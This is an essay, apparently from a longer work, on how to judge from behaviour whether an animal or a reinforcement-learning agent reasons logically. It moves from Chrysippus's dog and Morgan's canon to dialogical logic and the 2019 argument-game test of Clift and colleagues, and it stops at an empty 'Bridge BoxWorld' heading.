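# Judging from behaviour whether an animal or a trained agent reasons logically

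## What does it mean to ask whether an agent reasons logically?

Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether animals can reason logically, and much of the argument has been about one story. A dog chasing its quarry comes to a place where three roads meet. It sniffs at the first two roads, finds no scent on either, and runs down the third without sniffing. The story goes back to Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher and early logician of the third century BC. His own account has not survived, and the best-known version comes from Sextus Empiricus, a sceptic who wrote some four centuries later. According to Sextus, Chrysippus held that the dog "in effect reasons" as follows: the quarry went this way, that way, or the other; it did not go this way or that way; so it went the other.

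The same question now comes up about computer programs that learn by trial and error, for instance to play games or find their way through simulated buildings. Like someone watching the dog, someone watching such a program sees behaviour that looks like the result of reasoning and has to work out what produced it.

People have used the dog to make very different points. Sextus wanted to deflate human pride. Floridi's *Scepticism, Animal Rationality and the Fortune of Chrysippus' Dog* explains that the story belongs to an argument that animals and humans perceive the world differently and that nobody can say whose perceptions are right. Anyone who replies that humans have the better intellect must then account for a dog that does syllogisms, that is, derives a conclusion from two premises. Michel de Montaigne used the dog for a similar sceptical purpose in an essay of 1580. In March 1615 scholars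 at Cambridge debated before King James I whether dogs could make syllogisms. Aberdein's *Logic for Dogs* recounts the exchange. John Preston argued that a hound has one premise in its mind (the hare went this way or that way) and gets the other by smell (not this way). Matthew Wren answered that the hound relied on smell alone. The moderator, Simon Reade, agreed with Wren. The king, a keen huntsman, took Preston's side and told Reade to think more highly of his dogs or less highly of himself. Reade avoided contradicting the king by proposing that the king's dogs were exempt from the laws governing common hounds.

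Chrysippus may never have meant the story literally. The Stoics denied that animals have reason, and Floridi suspects the story was a teaching device. Being at a meeting of three roads was already a Greek idiom for being in doubt, so a logician who wanted to illustrate eliminating alternatives had a familiar image to use.

### Three things "logical" can mean

The dog's supposed inference is a disjunctive syllogism, the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to "B". With three roads, the dog needs it twice. The inference is valid, which means that the premises cannot all be true while the conclusion is false. Three statements, one for each road, can be true or false in eight combinations. "Not the first" and "not the second" leave two of these, and "one of the three" leaves only the one in which the third is true. *The Normative Status of Logic*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds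 the usual condition that the guarantee must come from the logical form of the statements. The inference is therefore equally valid when the statements are about cups, suspects or diagnoses.

(Not every logician accepts even this much. Aberdein notes that advocates of relevance logic, which requires premises to bear on their conclusions, blame disjunctive syllogism for letting irrelevant conclusions through. To them the dog is following a rule that is not a law of logic at all.)

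Someone who calls the dog logical might mean only that its behaviour conforms to logic, in that its choice matches the conclusion of a valid argument from its evidence. They might instead mean that the dog chooses by steps that respect logical form, and so would take the matching steps if the roads were replaced by cups. Or they might mean that the dog can give and assess reasons, so that it could notice a bad inference and withdraw it, or defend a good one. Much of the dispute about the dog comes from people shifting between these meanings.

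Definitions of rationality can leave this question unclear. In *Rationality*, an entry in an encyclopedia of animal behaviour, Blaisdell (2018) counts organisms and computing machines alike as rational if logic governs their behaviour, whatever the physical mechanism. This sensibly avoids ruling out machines or animals in advance. But "governs" could mean that the behaviour fits a logical rule, or that something in the agent makes it fit, and behaviour can fit a rule without anything in the agent making it do so.

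An agent can conform to a rational standard without reasoning logically. Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, give the example of starlings, which walk to food that is very close and fly to food that is further off, and so get the most energy for their effort. If rationality is just serving a goal efficiently, they argue, then one could assess a digestive system for rationality too. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, adapts another example from the philosopher Errol Lord, in which a football fan called Sam learns that Barcelona won and concludes that Real Madrid lost. The conclusion follows because the two teams were playing each other, but it fits the evidence only by accident, since Sam hates Real Madrid and would have concluded the same from almost any news.

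The dog's behaviour could fit a logical inference by accident in several ways. Wren gives the obvious explanation, that the scent from the third road reaches the dog while it is still at the junction, so it doesn't need to put its nose down. Some ancient versions seem designed to rule this out. In one the dog jumps into a deep shaft beside two tracks, and in another it leaps across a ditch, in each case after rejecting the other paths. Aberdein doubts that this works, since crossing a stream does not throw a scent hound off a trail. Plutarch objected instead that the dog has been following a track all along and can simply keep following it. Even without any scent, a dog that had learned from many hunts to try the left road, then the middle one, then run down the right one would behave exactly as Chrysippus describes, without thinking that the quarry must have gone somewhere.

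These dogs behave alike at this junction, so we can't tell them apart from a single chase, but they would behave differently in other conditions. If the wind reversed, the dog that smelled the hare from a distance would lose its advantage. If there were a fourth road, the dog acting from habit might still run down the third after two failures, while a dog eliminating alternatives would have two roads left to choose between.

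On a strict reading, which Melis sets out, a process respects logical form only if the reasoner grasps concepts such as "or" and "not" and draws the conclusion because the argument has a valid shape. Melis thinks this standard is too high, because ordinary human reasoning often fails to meet it. The psychologist Peter Wason devised a task in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to check a rule of the form "if this, then that". Most people choose wrongly when the rule is about vowels and even numbers but rightly when it is about sealed letters and the stamps they need, though the form is the same. Their reasoning therefore doesn't depend on form alone, so a fair test cannot require an animal to be perfectly indifferent to content. Some processes also reach the right answer without logical words. The philosopher Michael Rescorla, for example, has suggested that an animal might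 update something like a mental map by weighing probabilities.

The demand for reasons is a separate one. Philo of Alexandria, writing around the start of the Christian era, objected that observers read the syllogism into the dog. He pointed out that people look for things all the time and hardly ever go through a syllogism to find them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the dog must be reciting premises to itself, but a weaker one to the claim about process, because a person hunting for lost keys may well be eliminating rooms without putting the steps into words.

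Melis and Monsó distinguish responding to evidence from assessing it as evidence. A gazelle sees no predators at a waterhole and drinks, then hears a rustle in the bushes and runs. It has responded to evidence, but it need not have considered whether the evidence was good. They argue that a better sign of assessment is a response to information that undermines the evidence itself. For Chrysippus's dog, this might be information that a cold has dulled its nose. If the dog somehow registered this and went back to check the first two roads, it would be treating "no scent" as evidence that can fail. This is still less than defending an inference in argument, and it doesn't require the dog to be able to state the rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people too can be sensitive to a logical principle without being able to formulate it.

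An agent's ability to give reasons for a choice does not show how it made that choice either. A huntsman who took the third road because he saw a hare on it could still justify his choice with a valid disjunctive syllogism if asked.

### What follows, and what to believe

If the philosopher Gilbert Harman is right, logic does not even determine what the dog ought to conclude. He distinguishes logic, which is about what follows from what, from reasoning, which is about how to change one's beliefs. His example in *Logic and Reasoning* (1984) is modus ponens, the rule by which "p" and "if p then q" together imply "q". Someone who believes both premises need not come to believe q. If q is absurd, it may be better to give up one of the premises. If q is trivial, there may be no point in adding it, because a finite mind that stored every consequence of its beliefs would fill up with clutter.

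The dog has the same freedom. Given its evidence against the first two roads, it can conclude that the hare took the third, or that the hare left the road altogether, and go back to search the hedge. Logic only rules out believing both that the hare took one of the three roads and that it took none of them. Which belief the dog should give up depends on how good its nose is and what hares tend to do, which are not matters of logic.

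In a valid argument, the doubt about the conclusion can be as large as the doubts about all the premises added together. If a dog is 90 per cent sure of each of its three premises (one of the three roads, not the first, not the second), the argument guarantees only that the third road is at least 70 per cent likely to be right. It would be reasonable for the dog to sniff that road before taking it, yet the story is impressive because the dog doesn't. Melis finds a similar assumption in modern comparative psychology, where researchers have taken speed and near-absence of error as signs of deduction. He objects that certainty and deduction are separate. A mathematician can be unsure of a long but valid proof, and everyone is sure that the sun will rise tomorrow, although this can't be deduced from past sunrises.

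Harman still felt, "perhaps irrationally", that logic must have some special connection with reasoning, but said that nobody had yet explained what it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers one natural answer, which is that reasoners want true beliefs, and whatever follows from true premises is also true. That seems right, but it does not give a simple rule such as "believe whatever follows". Behaviour is hard for an observer to interpret because an agent may be reasoning well even if it fails to act on a valid conclusion, and may act on one at once without reasoning at all.

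### The trained agent

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by rewarding what it does. The agent acts in an environment, such as a simulated maze. The environment's state at each moment includes things like where the agent and the target are. The agent gets some information about the state and chooses an action, and the state changes. From time to time the agent receives a reward, a number such as 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise. One run from start to finish is called an episode, and training may take millions of them.

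The agent's policy is the function it uses to choose an action in each situation. In many modern systems, a neural network computes the policy, and the network's output depends on many numbers called weights. The weights are more or less random at first, and so is the behaviour. Training gradually adjusts the weights so that actions that tend to lead to more reward become more likely.

In a maze with three corridors and a target at the end of one, a trained agent might look into the first corridor, look into the second, and then head down the third at full speed. Chrysippus's dog did the same, and the same kinds of explanation are possible. The agent may keep track of which corridors it has ruled out, it may have learned a fixed order of search, or it may be responding to some detail of the simulation, such as a slight change of colour near the target. These policies earn the same reward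 if they reach the target equally often and equally fast, so the reward does not favour the one that eliminates alternatives.

The agent also resembles the animal in that neither can explain its own reasoning. An observer can at least ask a person why they took the third road, though the answer may be unreliable. The dog has no words, and an agent of this kind outputs only moves. (Language models do output words, but that raises other problems.) The agent is much easier to study in one respect, because its makers can keep a complete record of its training, rerun it as often as they like and inspect every weight. But the weights are not written as rules, so nobody can read a syllogism in them the way they can read a proof.

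### Morgan's canon

When several explanations fit the same behaviour, people who study animals have often applied a principle that the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan published in the 1890s. Morgan's canon is that an action should not be explained by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can account for it. One of Morgan's own examples, illustrated in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, was his dog, which opened a gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan's explanation was that the dog had first lifted the latch by accident and then learned from the result, though an onlooker might credit it with understanding latches. By the same standard, scent or habit is enough to explain the behaviour of Chrysippus's dog.

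Morgan did not treat his canon as a rule for preferring the simplest explanation, though many psychologists have read it that way. Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, quotes Morgan's remark that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". Morgan thought that reason could often seem the simpler explanation of clever behaviour, which was why people naively adopted it. He observed that an earthquake would be a simpler explanation of the Colorado canyon than ages of slow erosion.

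"Simple" can mean several things, and the simplest process is not always the most likely. Fitzpatrick points out in *Against Morgan's Canon* that an explanation by association may need more assumptions about the animal's past experience than an explanation by a cleverer kind of learning. Similarly, if humans and a closely related primate behave in similar ways, one ability inherited from a common ancestor may be a simpler hypothesis than two separate mechanisms. It is as much a mistake to credit an animal with too little ability as with too much. If the evidence is not enough to decide between two explanations, an observer can decline to choose.

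Morgan's canon could mean that the observer should accept the lower explanation, or only that the observer should hold back from the higher one until the lower ones have failed. Fitzpatrick rejects both readings and finds that Morgan used both. Accepting the lower explanation by default looks hard to defend, since it draws a conclusion from a lack of evidence. Holding back is more reasonable, at least where there is independent evidence that the animal has the lower ability.

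Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, argue that Morgan had a better case for his canon than philosophers usually allow. He assumed that any organism with a higher faculty also has the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. On these assumptions, behaviour that the lower faculty can already produce is poor evidence for the higher one. It is unclear how much of this argument applies to trained agents. Training favours whatever raises reward, which is roughly similar to evolutionary advantage, but nothing guarantees that a network acquires simple abilities first and keeps them.

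With a trained agent, though, an observer can often check the training record to see whether the agent ever met the situations that a habit would require, where a biologist has to guess. New mazes are also easy to build, but the observer still has to decide which ones to build and how to interpret the results. A 2019 proposal by Clift, Doryn, Murfet and Wallbridge, for instance, treats logic as the study of strategies for winning games of argument and has the observer watch many games. With any such method, as with the dog at the crossroads, the observer must decide what an agent would have to do, and in how many different situations, before steps that respect logical form explain its success better than a habit, a stray cue or a rule that works only for roads.

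## How can logic be understood as a game of argument?

The idea that logic is about winning arguments is roughly as old as logic. Aristotle developed much of his early logic in two works on debating, the *Topics* and *On Sophistical Refutations*. *Ancestor Worship in The Logic of Games* (Woods, 2013) sets out the rules of the debates Aristotle had in mind. An answerer upholds a thesis, and a questioner asks yes-or-no questions. The answerer must answer honestly and cannot take an answer back. The questioner wins by deducing the opposite of the thesis, using only what the answerer has conceded as premises.

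Suppose the answerer's thesis is that no dog reasons. The questioner asks whether everything that rules out alternatives reasons, then whether some dogs rule out alternatives, and the answerer says yes to both. It follows that some dogs reason, which contradicts the thesis, so the answerer has lost. As Woods points out, a refutation of this kind shows only that the thesis and the two answers cannot all be true. It doesn't prove that some dogs reason, because one of the answers may be wrong.

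Although the questioner attacks the thesis, the questioner is also the one who has to prove something. In modern argument games the player with that job is the prover, who defends a claim. The refuter challenges the claim and may have granted some premises beforehand. (Many authors call them the proponent and the opponent.)

Woods holds that Aristotle invented logic to serve debate, but that a valid deduction would still be valid if nobody ever used it against an opponent. Some modern logicians have gone further and used the game of argument to define validity.

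### Lorenzen and Lorenz's rules

The German logician Paul Lorenzen presented the first modern argument game at a congress in Venice in 1958 and developed it with Kuno Lorenz. According to Krabbe's *Dialogue Logic Restituted*, Lorenzen wanted a clear test of which mathematical statements are meaningful. He proposed that people understand a sentence only if they know how they would attack and defend it.

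The prover begins by stating a thesis, and the players then take turns. Each move either challenges something the other player has said or answers a challenge. A player who has to move and can't loses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) gives a rule for each logical word, and the rules are the same whichever player uses the word:

| One player states | The other challenges by | The first player answers by |
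|---|---|---|
| A and B | choosing one half and asking for it | stating that half |
| A or B | asking which | choosing A or B and stating it |
| if A then B | stating A | stating B |
| not A | stating A | (there is no answer) |
| everything is F | naming a thing | stating that this thing is F |
| something is F | asking for an example | naming a thing and stating that it is F |

When a player says "A and B", the challenger chooses which half the player must defend, because the player should be able to defend either. When a player says "A or B", the player chooses which half to defend, having promised only one of them. If a player says "not A" and the other player then states A, the first player has no direct answer and can only try to challenge A.

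That is impossible if A is an atomic sentence, which is one with no logical words in it, such as "the hare took the left road". The table has no way to challenge such a sentence. Lorenzen and Lorenz therefore added a restriction: the prover may assert an atomic sentence only after the refuter has asserted it. The refuter has no such restriction. Without this rule, the prover could win by asserting any useful atomic sentence, since the refuter could not challenge it. Because the prover must instead rely on what the refuter has already said, facts about hares and roads make no difference to who can win. This is how the game captures the idea that validity depends on form.

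In a game about the thesis "if A and B, then A", the refuter challenges the thesis by stating "A and B". The prover should answer with A but may not assert it until the refuter has, so the prover asks the refuter for the left half of "A and B". The refuter has to state A, the prover repeats it, and the refuter has no move left.

Krabbe finds the restriction awkward, since it seems to stop a prover from starting with an atomic thesis that the refuter has not already conceded. In a version he published with Else Barth, the prover may claim an atomic sentence without that concession, and wins the exchange by replying "You said so yourself!" once the refuter has conceded it. One can then show that a prover loses nothing by keeping to Lorenzen's restriction, so it becomes good strategy instead of a rule.

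### The dog's inference as a game

*Logic, Games and Interaction*, a chapter of the logic course Logic in Action, opens with the disjunctive syllogism as an example of a short game. Chrysippus's dog can illustrate the game, with two roads instead of three for simplicity. A is "the hare took the left road" and B is "the hare took the right road". The refuter has granted "A or B" and "not A", and the prover claims B.

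1. The refuter challenges the prover to defend B. The prover cannot simply assert B, because the refuter has not yet asserted it.
2. The prover turns to "A or B" and asks the refuter which of the two holds.
3. The refuter must choose. If the refuter says B, the prover repeats it as the defence of the original claim, and the refuter has nothing left to say. If the refuter says A, the prover states A as a challenge to the refuter's own "not A". That challenge has no answer, and the refuter cannot challenge A because it is atomic.

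The prover wins either way, and doesn't need to know where the hare went. The prover asks the refuter to choose between A and B. If the refuter answers B, the prover repeats it, and if the refuter answers A, the prover points out that it contradicts "not A". A single play shows only one of these branches. An observer who watches a refuter answer B will see the prover repeat what the refuter just said, which a parrot could do, and won't learn how the prover would have responded to A.

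The prover never has a real choice in this game. The prover cannot start by challenging "not A", because that would mean asserting A, so the only legal move is to ask about "A or B". Once the refuter has answered, there is again only one legal move, as long as nobody may ask the same question twice. A prover who picked legal moves at random would win every time, because the logic is in the rules and the player only has to obey them.

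In other games, the prover must choose. One in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the thesis "either A and B, or else if A then A". When the refuter asks which, a prover who picks "A and B" loses, because the refuter then asks for A, which the prover may not assert. The prover wins by picking "if A then A", because the refuter can challenge it only by stating A, which the prover then repeats. Someone choosing at random would lose about half the time, so regular success in games like this is better evidence that the player has a good strategy.

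### Validity as a winning strategy

A prover can also win because the refuter plays badly. The thesis "A, and if A then A" is not valid, since A might be false. But if the refuter asks for the second half, the prover wins just as before. A better refuter would ask for the first half and win at once. To show that a thesis is valid, the prover therefore needs a winning strategy, one that wins whatever the refuter does, rather than a win in a single play.

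The central result about these games is that a sentence is valid exactly when the prover has a winning strategy for it. A conclusion follows from premises exactly when the prover has a winning strategy for the conclusion against a refuter who grants the premises. Walter Felscher gave the first correct and complete proof for one version of the rules in 1985, and Nicolas Clerbout proved a corresponding result for classical logic in 2014.

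Drawing a winning strategy as a tree makes it easier to see why this should be true. Wherever the prover moves, the tree has one branch, since the strategy fixes the move. Wherever the refuter moves, it has a branch for every possible reply, and these replies are the cases that a proof has to cover. The tree for the two-road game splits once, and its two branches match the two cases of an ordinary proof. In the first case we suppose A, which contradicts "not A". In the second we suppose B, which is the conclusion.

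If a thesis isn't valid, the refuter has a winning strategy instead. This follows from the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's theorem that one player always has a winning strategy in a two-player game with a fixed maximum length, no draws, and every move visible to both players. Logic in Action describes how to find out which player has it by working backwards from the final positions, each marked with the name of its winner. An earlier position gets the name of the player about to move if that player can reach a position already marked with their name. It gets the other player's name if every move leads to a position marked for the other player. The player whose name marks the starting position has the winning strategy.

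For sentences with "every" and "some", there may be infinitely many moves to consider, and no general procedure can decide which of these sentences are valid. Yet each play ends, and anyone can see who won. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues from this that winning a single play is not the same as validity, because if it were, validity would be much easier to decide than it is.

Which sentences count as valid also depends on the rules for taking turns. Suppose the prover claims "A or not A" and the refuter asks which. The prover cannot yet assert A and so has to say "not A", which the refuter challenges by stating A. If the rules allow players to answer an earlier challenge again, the prover can return to the first one and win by saying A, now that the refuter has stated it. This gives classical logic. If players must deal with the latest challenge first, the prover has no reply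 and loses, which gives intuitionistic logic, where "A or not A" is not a general law. Both games use the same rules for the logical words. An observer judging whether an agent reasons logically therefore has to specify which game it is playing, or an agent that reasons correctly by intuitionistic rules will seem to be making mistakes in classical logic.

There are intermediate achievements between winning one play and having a winning strategy. Krabbe's list of them, adapted from one by Barth and Jo Martens, includes winning every line of argument that a particular refuter brings up until that refuter runs out of ideas. He sees nothing wrong with winning in this sense, or even with winning a single line, but it is a mistake to claim more than one has achieved, such as having proved a thesis after only meeting one critic's objections.

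### Games about truth and games about proofs

Lorenzen's games are easy to confuse with those of the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, which are about truth in a particular situation. Hodges (2010), in *Four paradigms for logical games*, lists the two as different types of game. (His other two types are a medieval form of debate and a game for comparing mathematical structures.)

In Hintikka's game, two players disagree about whether a sentence is true in a model, which is a collection of objects and the facts about them. The verifier says the sentence is true and the falsifier says it is false. The verifier chooses which half of an "or" to continue with, the falsifier chooses for "and", and at a "not" they swap roles. When they reach an atomic sentence, they check the facts, and the verifier wins if the sentence is true. For example, suppose the model has two objects and the sentence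 is "for every object there is a different one". The falsifier picks an object, and then the verifier has to pick a different one. Each player wins two of the four possible plays, but the verifier has a winning strategy, which is to pick whichever object the falsifier did not. In general, a sentence is true in a model exactly when the verifier has a winning strategy.

This difference matters for the dog. Suppose the hare took the third road, and the sentence is "the hare took the first road, the second or the third". In Hintikka's game the verifier wins by choosing the third, and a verifier who can smell the hare will always choose correctly. The hound that Matthew Wren described at Cambridge, which relied on smell alone, would therefore play this game very well. Smell would not help it in Lorenzen's game, where nobody checks the roads and the prover can rely only on what the refuter has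 said. So if an agent can find the answer in its surroundings, its success may show that it can win a game about truth, but leave open whether it can win one about what follows from what.

Lorenzen's result is about whether a winning strategy exists. In the 1990s Andreas Blass, Martin Hyland, Samson Abramsky and others studied the strategies themselves, using linear logic, in which a premise can be used only once. Each sentence corresponds to a game, and a proof of the sentence is a winning strategy. To prove "if A then B", a player plays two games side by side, as prover in B and as refuter in A, and can use what happens in one to decide what to do in the other. To prove "if A then A", the player only has to copy the opponent's moves from each game into the other. In the same way, a beginner can play White against one chess grandmaster and Black against another without losing both games.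 Proofs can also be combined, because playing a strategy for "if A then B" against a strategy for "if B then C" in B produces a strategy for "if A then C".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games*, by Wilfrid Hodges and Jouko Väänänen, describes this approach as attractive because it gives a meaning to each step of a proof, whereas validity alone only sorts sentences into provable and unprovable. They also note that the games still didn't match linear logic perfectly. If each step has its own meaning, two players could both win every play of a game while using different proofs, so an observer can't tell how an agent reasons from its wins alone.

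### An opponent built into the method

Most proofs don't look like games, because a mathematician writes them alone and only one voice appears on the page. The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes has an explanation for this. In *The Prover–Skeptic Dialogues* (Dutilh Novaes, 2020), she argues that neither Lorenzen nor Hintikka gives a satisfactory philosophical account of deduction, and offers her own, adapted from the philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos.

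Dutilh Novaes calls her players Prover and Skeptic. They correspond to the prover and the refuter, but the refuter's job is different from the one in Lorenzen's game. In *A precis of the dialogical account of deduction*, the refuter can grant premises, offer a counterexample to a step, or ask for a clearer explanation of it. Granting premises for the sake of argument requires people to put their own beliefs aside, which she thinks takes some training. The threat of counterexamples explains why each step in a deduction has to preserve truth without exception. If no step has a counterexample, the refuter cannot defeat the proof whatever information comes up, so the proof is a winning strategy.

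The game includes requests for explanation because a proof can be safe from counterexamples and still be useless. Dutilh Novaes imagines a prover who gets the refuter to grant the basic axioms of number theory and then goes straight to Fermat's Last Theorem. This step has no counterexample, since the theorem is true, but it would convince nobody. A prover who only wanted to win would take leaps like this all the time. Provers break their arguments into small steps because the two players are also cooperating, and both want to understand why the conclusion is true.

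On this account, people in ancient Greece gave proofs aloud to opponents who could object. When proofs came to be written down, the method "internalized" the opponent. A good written proof avoids the flaws an opponent would have looked for, namely gaps and steps open to counterexample.

One reader objected that Dutilh Novaes's account does not separate a claim about where proof came from from a claim about what proof is. The first, the reader argued, needs historical evidence and may not tell us much about proof today. The second is false if it means that proofs are literally dialogues, and weak if it means only that thinking of them as dialogues is helpful. Dutilh Novaes replied that "a proof is and is not a dialogue". Proofs no longer have two active participants, but she believes that origins shape what a thing becomes, and that proofs keep real features of dialogue.

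I don't think this fully meets the objection, because something can keep features of its origin without needing them. But her account has a testable consequence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on her view people's reasoning should come closer to classical logic the more familiar they are with certain kinds of dialogue, such as the questioning in school tests. If so, a person who fails a reasoning task may not have understood what game the experimenter was playing, and an animal is even less likely to understand it.

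### Why should the prover want to win?

Hodges has questioned the whole approach, granting that games are useful in logic but asking what they explain. Talk of a game seems to give the prover a motive, and a motive explains something only if we know what winning achieves. Hodges wants a realistic story in which someone is trying to do something we can understand, and succeeding amounts to winning the game. He calls this the Dawkins question, after the biologist Richard Dawkins, who asked something similar about games in evolutionary theory.

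Hintikka described the verifier as "Myself", looking for some object, and the falsifier as a hostile Nature that cannot be trusted to provide it. Hodges and Väänänen reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Nature's motives are irrelevant and that nothing in the game corresponds to looking. They also object to Lorenzen's description of the refuter's moves as "attacks". If someone claims "A and B" and an examiner asks for a proof of A alone, the examiner is closer to helping than attacking, because the request halves the work.

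Krabbe agrees that "attack" is the wrong word and prefers "challenge". He doesn't accept that helpful moves make the contest unreal. Many competitive games have rules that can force players to help each other, and a refuter who asks about A may plan to ask about B later. He also gives an example of the sort of story Hodges wants. Abelard believes that God is omnipotent. Eloise tells him that he must then accept that God can create a stone too heavy for God to lift. She need not believe this herself. She is trying to show Abelard that he can't reject it while keeping his other beliefs, and she succeeds if she can answer each of his challenges.

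This seems to me a good answer for this kind of argument, and it brings the game back to Aristotle's questioner, who also tries to beat people with their own concessions. (Woods reports that the philosopher Mathieu Marion had suggested looking for an answer to Hodges in Greek debate.) But the answer works because Eloise wants to change what Abelard accepts, whereas the dog at the crossroads wants the hare. A trained agent gets its reward for reaching a target, and its designers would have to arrange the task carefully for that to amount to winning an argument.

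### Does the game explain logic or presuppose it?

The other worry is that players may need logic before they can play. A player who has said "if A then B" must be ready to state B when the other player states A, and this looks very much like reasoning by modus ponens. Hodges and Väänänen add that Lorenzen failed to distinguish stating something from assuming, conceding or querying it. They leave open whether anyone could define all these acts without presupposing some logic.

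The match between winning strategies and valid sentences was also unsurprising. According to Hodges and Väänänen, it took "a certain amount of pushing and shoving" to write rules that gave intuitionistic logic. Krabbe admits that most people in the field, himself included, are delighted when their rules produce a known logic, because they can then "prove completeness and get their papers published". If logicians adjust the rules until the right sentences have winning strategies, the match does not show that logic was about arguing all along.

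In a published debate with Krabbe, Hodges concludes that games supply helpful metaphors and representations but no real analysis of logical concepts. Krabbe replies that the alternatives have the same problem. Defining validity by rules of proof requires someone to justify the rules, while defining it by models requires an explanation of "and" that itself uses the word "and". He concludes that dialogues are a third way to do logic, no worse to begin with than the other two.

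The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logics for Analyzing Games* (2019) distinguishes a weak thesis, that games are a natural tool for analysing and teaching logic, from a strong one, that for some logical systems games give the logical words their meaning. The weak thesis is enough for judging an agent by its behaviour. If an argument is valid exactly when the prover has a winning strategy, then an agent with a winning strategy can answer every possible challenge, whether or not the strong thesis is true.

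The circularity still causes a practical problem, as in the two-road game, where a prover making random legal moves would always win. If a programmer builds an environment that blocks illegal moves, an agent may look logical because of the programmer's reasoning rather than its own. To credit the agent with logical reasoning, an observer would need either a game in which legal moves can lose or an agent that had to learn the rules for itself.

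### An agent with no one to argue with

A dog or an agent in a maze has nobody to argue with, but that need not rule out argument games, because one mind can play both sides. *Logic in play* argues for splitting logical notions into roles partly because a mind can then play against itself and test a claim as hard as possible. People do this when they look for gaps in their own proofs. Dutilh Novaes's internalized opponent is a version of the same idea, but on her account people internalized it through centuries of public debate and written mathematics. Dogs have had neither, so if she is right about how people came to deduce, a dog that eliminates alternatives must have acquired the ability in some other way.

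The world might also stand in for the opponent, as in Hintikka's story about Nature and in the 2019 proposal by Clift and colleagues, which gives the refuter's role to the agent's environment. The junction then supplies "left or right", and the dog's nose supplies "not left". But a good refuter looks for the reply that the prover can't handle, and the environment doesn't. If the hares in some wood always run to the right, a dog that always turns right will never lose, even though a hare that ran left would expose it. Someone has to find that case, and with animals and trained agents it will usually have to be the experimenter.

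## What test does the argument-game view propose, and what happened when it was tried?

In *Logic and the 2-Simplicial Transformer*, Clift, Doryn and colleagues (2019) turned the idea of logic as a game of argument into a test for trained agents and tried it on their own agent. The paper is mostly about the design of a neural network. The test is in an appendix, where they begin by admitting that it is "no simple matter" to define logical reasoning or to recognise it in an animal or a trained agent.

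The argument-game view starts from a reading of Aristotle on which he studied general patterns of argument to find strategies for winning debates. Besides the prover and the refuter, it includes an observer, who tries to learn which patterns partway through a game predict the winner. Someone who had watched enough Greek debates might notice, for example, that people who have conceded "every hound is a dog" and "every dog is an animal" never succeed in denying that every hound is an animal. The same pattern would turn up in debates about ships. The observer could then give the pattern to a questioner as a rule for winning.

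### The conditions

Suppose an observer watches a player over a series of games and finds that the player follows an explicit strategy, based on general patterns in a large number of games, and almost always wins by following it. Clift and colleagues then count a part of that strategy as logical reasoning to the degree that its rules do not depend on the particulars of the game.

The test requires a series of games because a player might apply the right rules once and fail on every similar occasion. The strategy has to come from general patterns because a player could also win by memorising a reply to every question already asked. Anyone could read and check such a list, but it would not help with a new question.

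The player has to win "almost always" rather than always because human mathematicians make mistakes, and a definition of logical reasoning that excluded them would be useless. Clift and colleagues don't say how often the player must win. They note that, as in Lorenzen's games, a prover without a proof can still win if the refuter asks for the wrong thing, and that only playing according to a proof guarantees a win.

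The last condition applies to parts of a strategy and comes in degrees. A debater might have one rule to get opponents to concede a general statement before its instances, and another to raise the hard questions late in the day, when a certain opponent gets careless. Both rules win debates, but only the first could count as logic. So by this definition a player's reasoning can be partly logical, which seems right for people too.

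Clift and colleagues see two obstacles to using the definition. A player's strategy is usually implicit, so the observer has no rules to read. Even when the observer can identify some of the rules, there is often no clear way to decide which are domain-specific.

### The agent, the environment and the optimiser

In the reinforcement learning version, the agent plays the prover and the environment plays the refuter. In each episode the environment presents a sequent Γ ⊢ G, which consists of premises Γ and a conclusion G to be proved from them. It picks the sequent at random from those in which the premises are sufficient to prove the conclusion. The agent tries to build a proof through its actions. It gets a positive reward if it succeeds and a negative one if it commits to a line of proof that cannot succeed.

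The optimisation process, which adjusts the agent's weights during training, takes the observer's role. Many agents learn to estimate, from any position, how much reward they can still expect. If winning brings reward, learning this estimate is much the same as learning to predict who will win, which was the observer's job.

The match is not perfect, though. Aristotle's observer stands apart from the debate and produces patterns that other people can read, whereas the optimisation process changes the player directly and leaves whatever patterns it finds in the weights. If training succeeds and the agent wins nearly every episode, Clift and colleagues say that the weights are "by definition" an implicit strategy for proving the sequents. Training doesn't produce the explicit statement of that strategy that the definition requires, so somebody else still has to find out what the strategy is.

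In the game that Clift and colleagues used, the environment plays the refuter, but it only sets the puzzle and enforces the rules, as in a game of patience. A winning strategy for one puzzle is therefore just a list of moves. Because the refuter's only choice is which puzzle to set, an observer can learn about the agent's general strategy only by comparing what it does on many different puzzles.

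### A copy of the strategy in the weights

Clift and colleagues propose to deal with implicit strategies by looking inside the network. They write that there would be "no reason to deny" that logical reasoning is present if someone found, in the network's weights and workings, an isomorphic image of an explicit strategy that we recognise as logically correct. In such an image, each state of the strategy would have its own counterpart in the network, and so would each step from one state to the next.

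A trained network is unlikely to match a logically correct strategy exactly, so the proposed test is to what extent one can find an approximate homomorphic image of such a strategy in the network. A homomorphic image keeps the order of the steps but may merge some of the states. For example, a strategy might distinguish between ruling out the left road first and ruling out the right road first, while the network has a single state for "one road ruled out" and still continues correctly. "Approximate" means that the match may occasionally fail.

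This makes the answer a matter of degree, like the definition behind the test. But Clift and colleagues do not say how good the approximation must be or what counts as a state of the network. Both matter, because with loose enough matching almost any system could be called a copy of almost any strategy. They hoped researchers would eventually automate the search with "logic probes", modelled on existing tools for reading information out of networks.

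The proposal also moves away from behaviour, since it begins with an observer watching games and ends with someone examining the agent's weights. Only the first part can be applied to animals.

### Bridge BoxWorld

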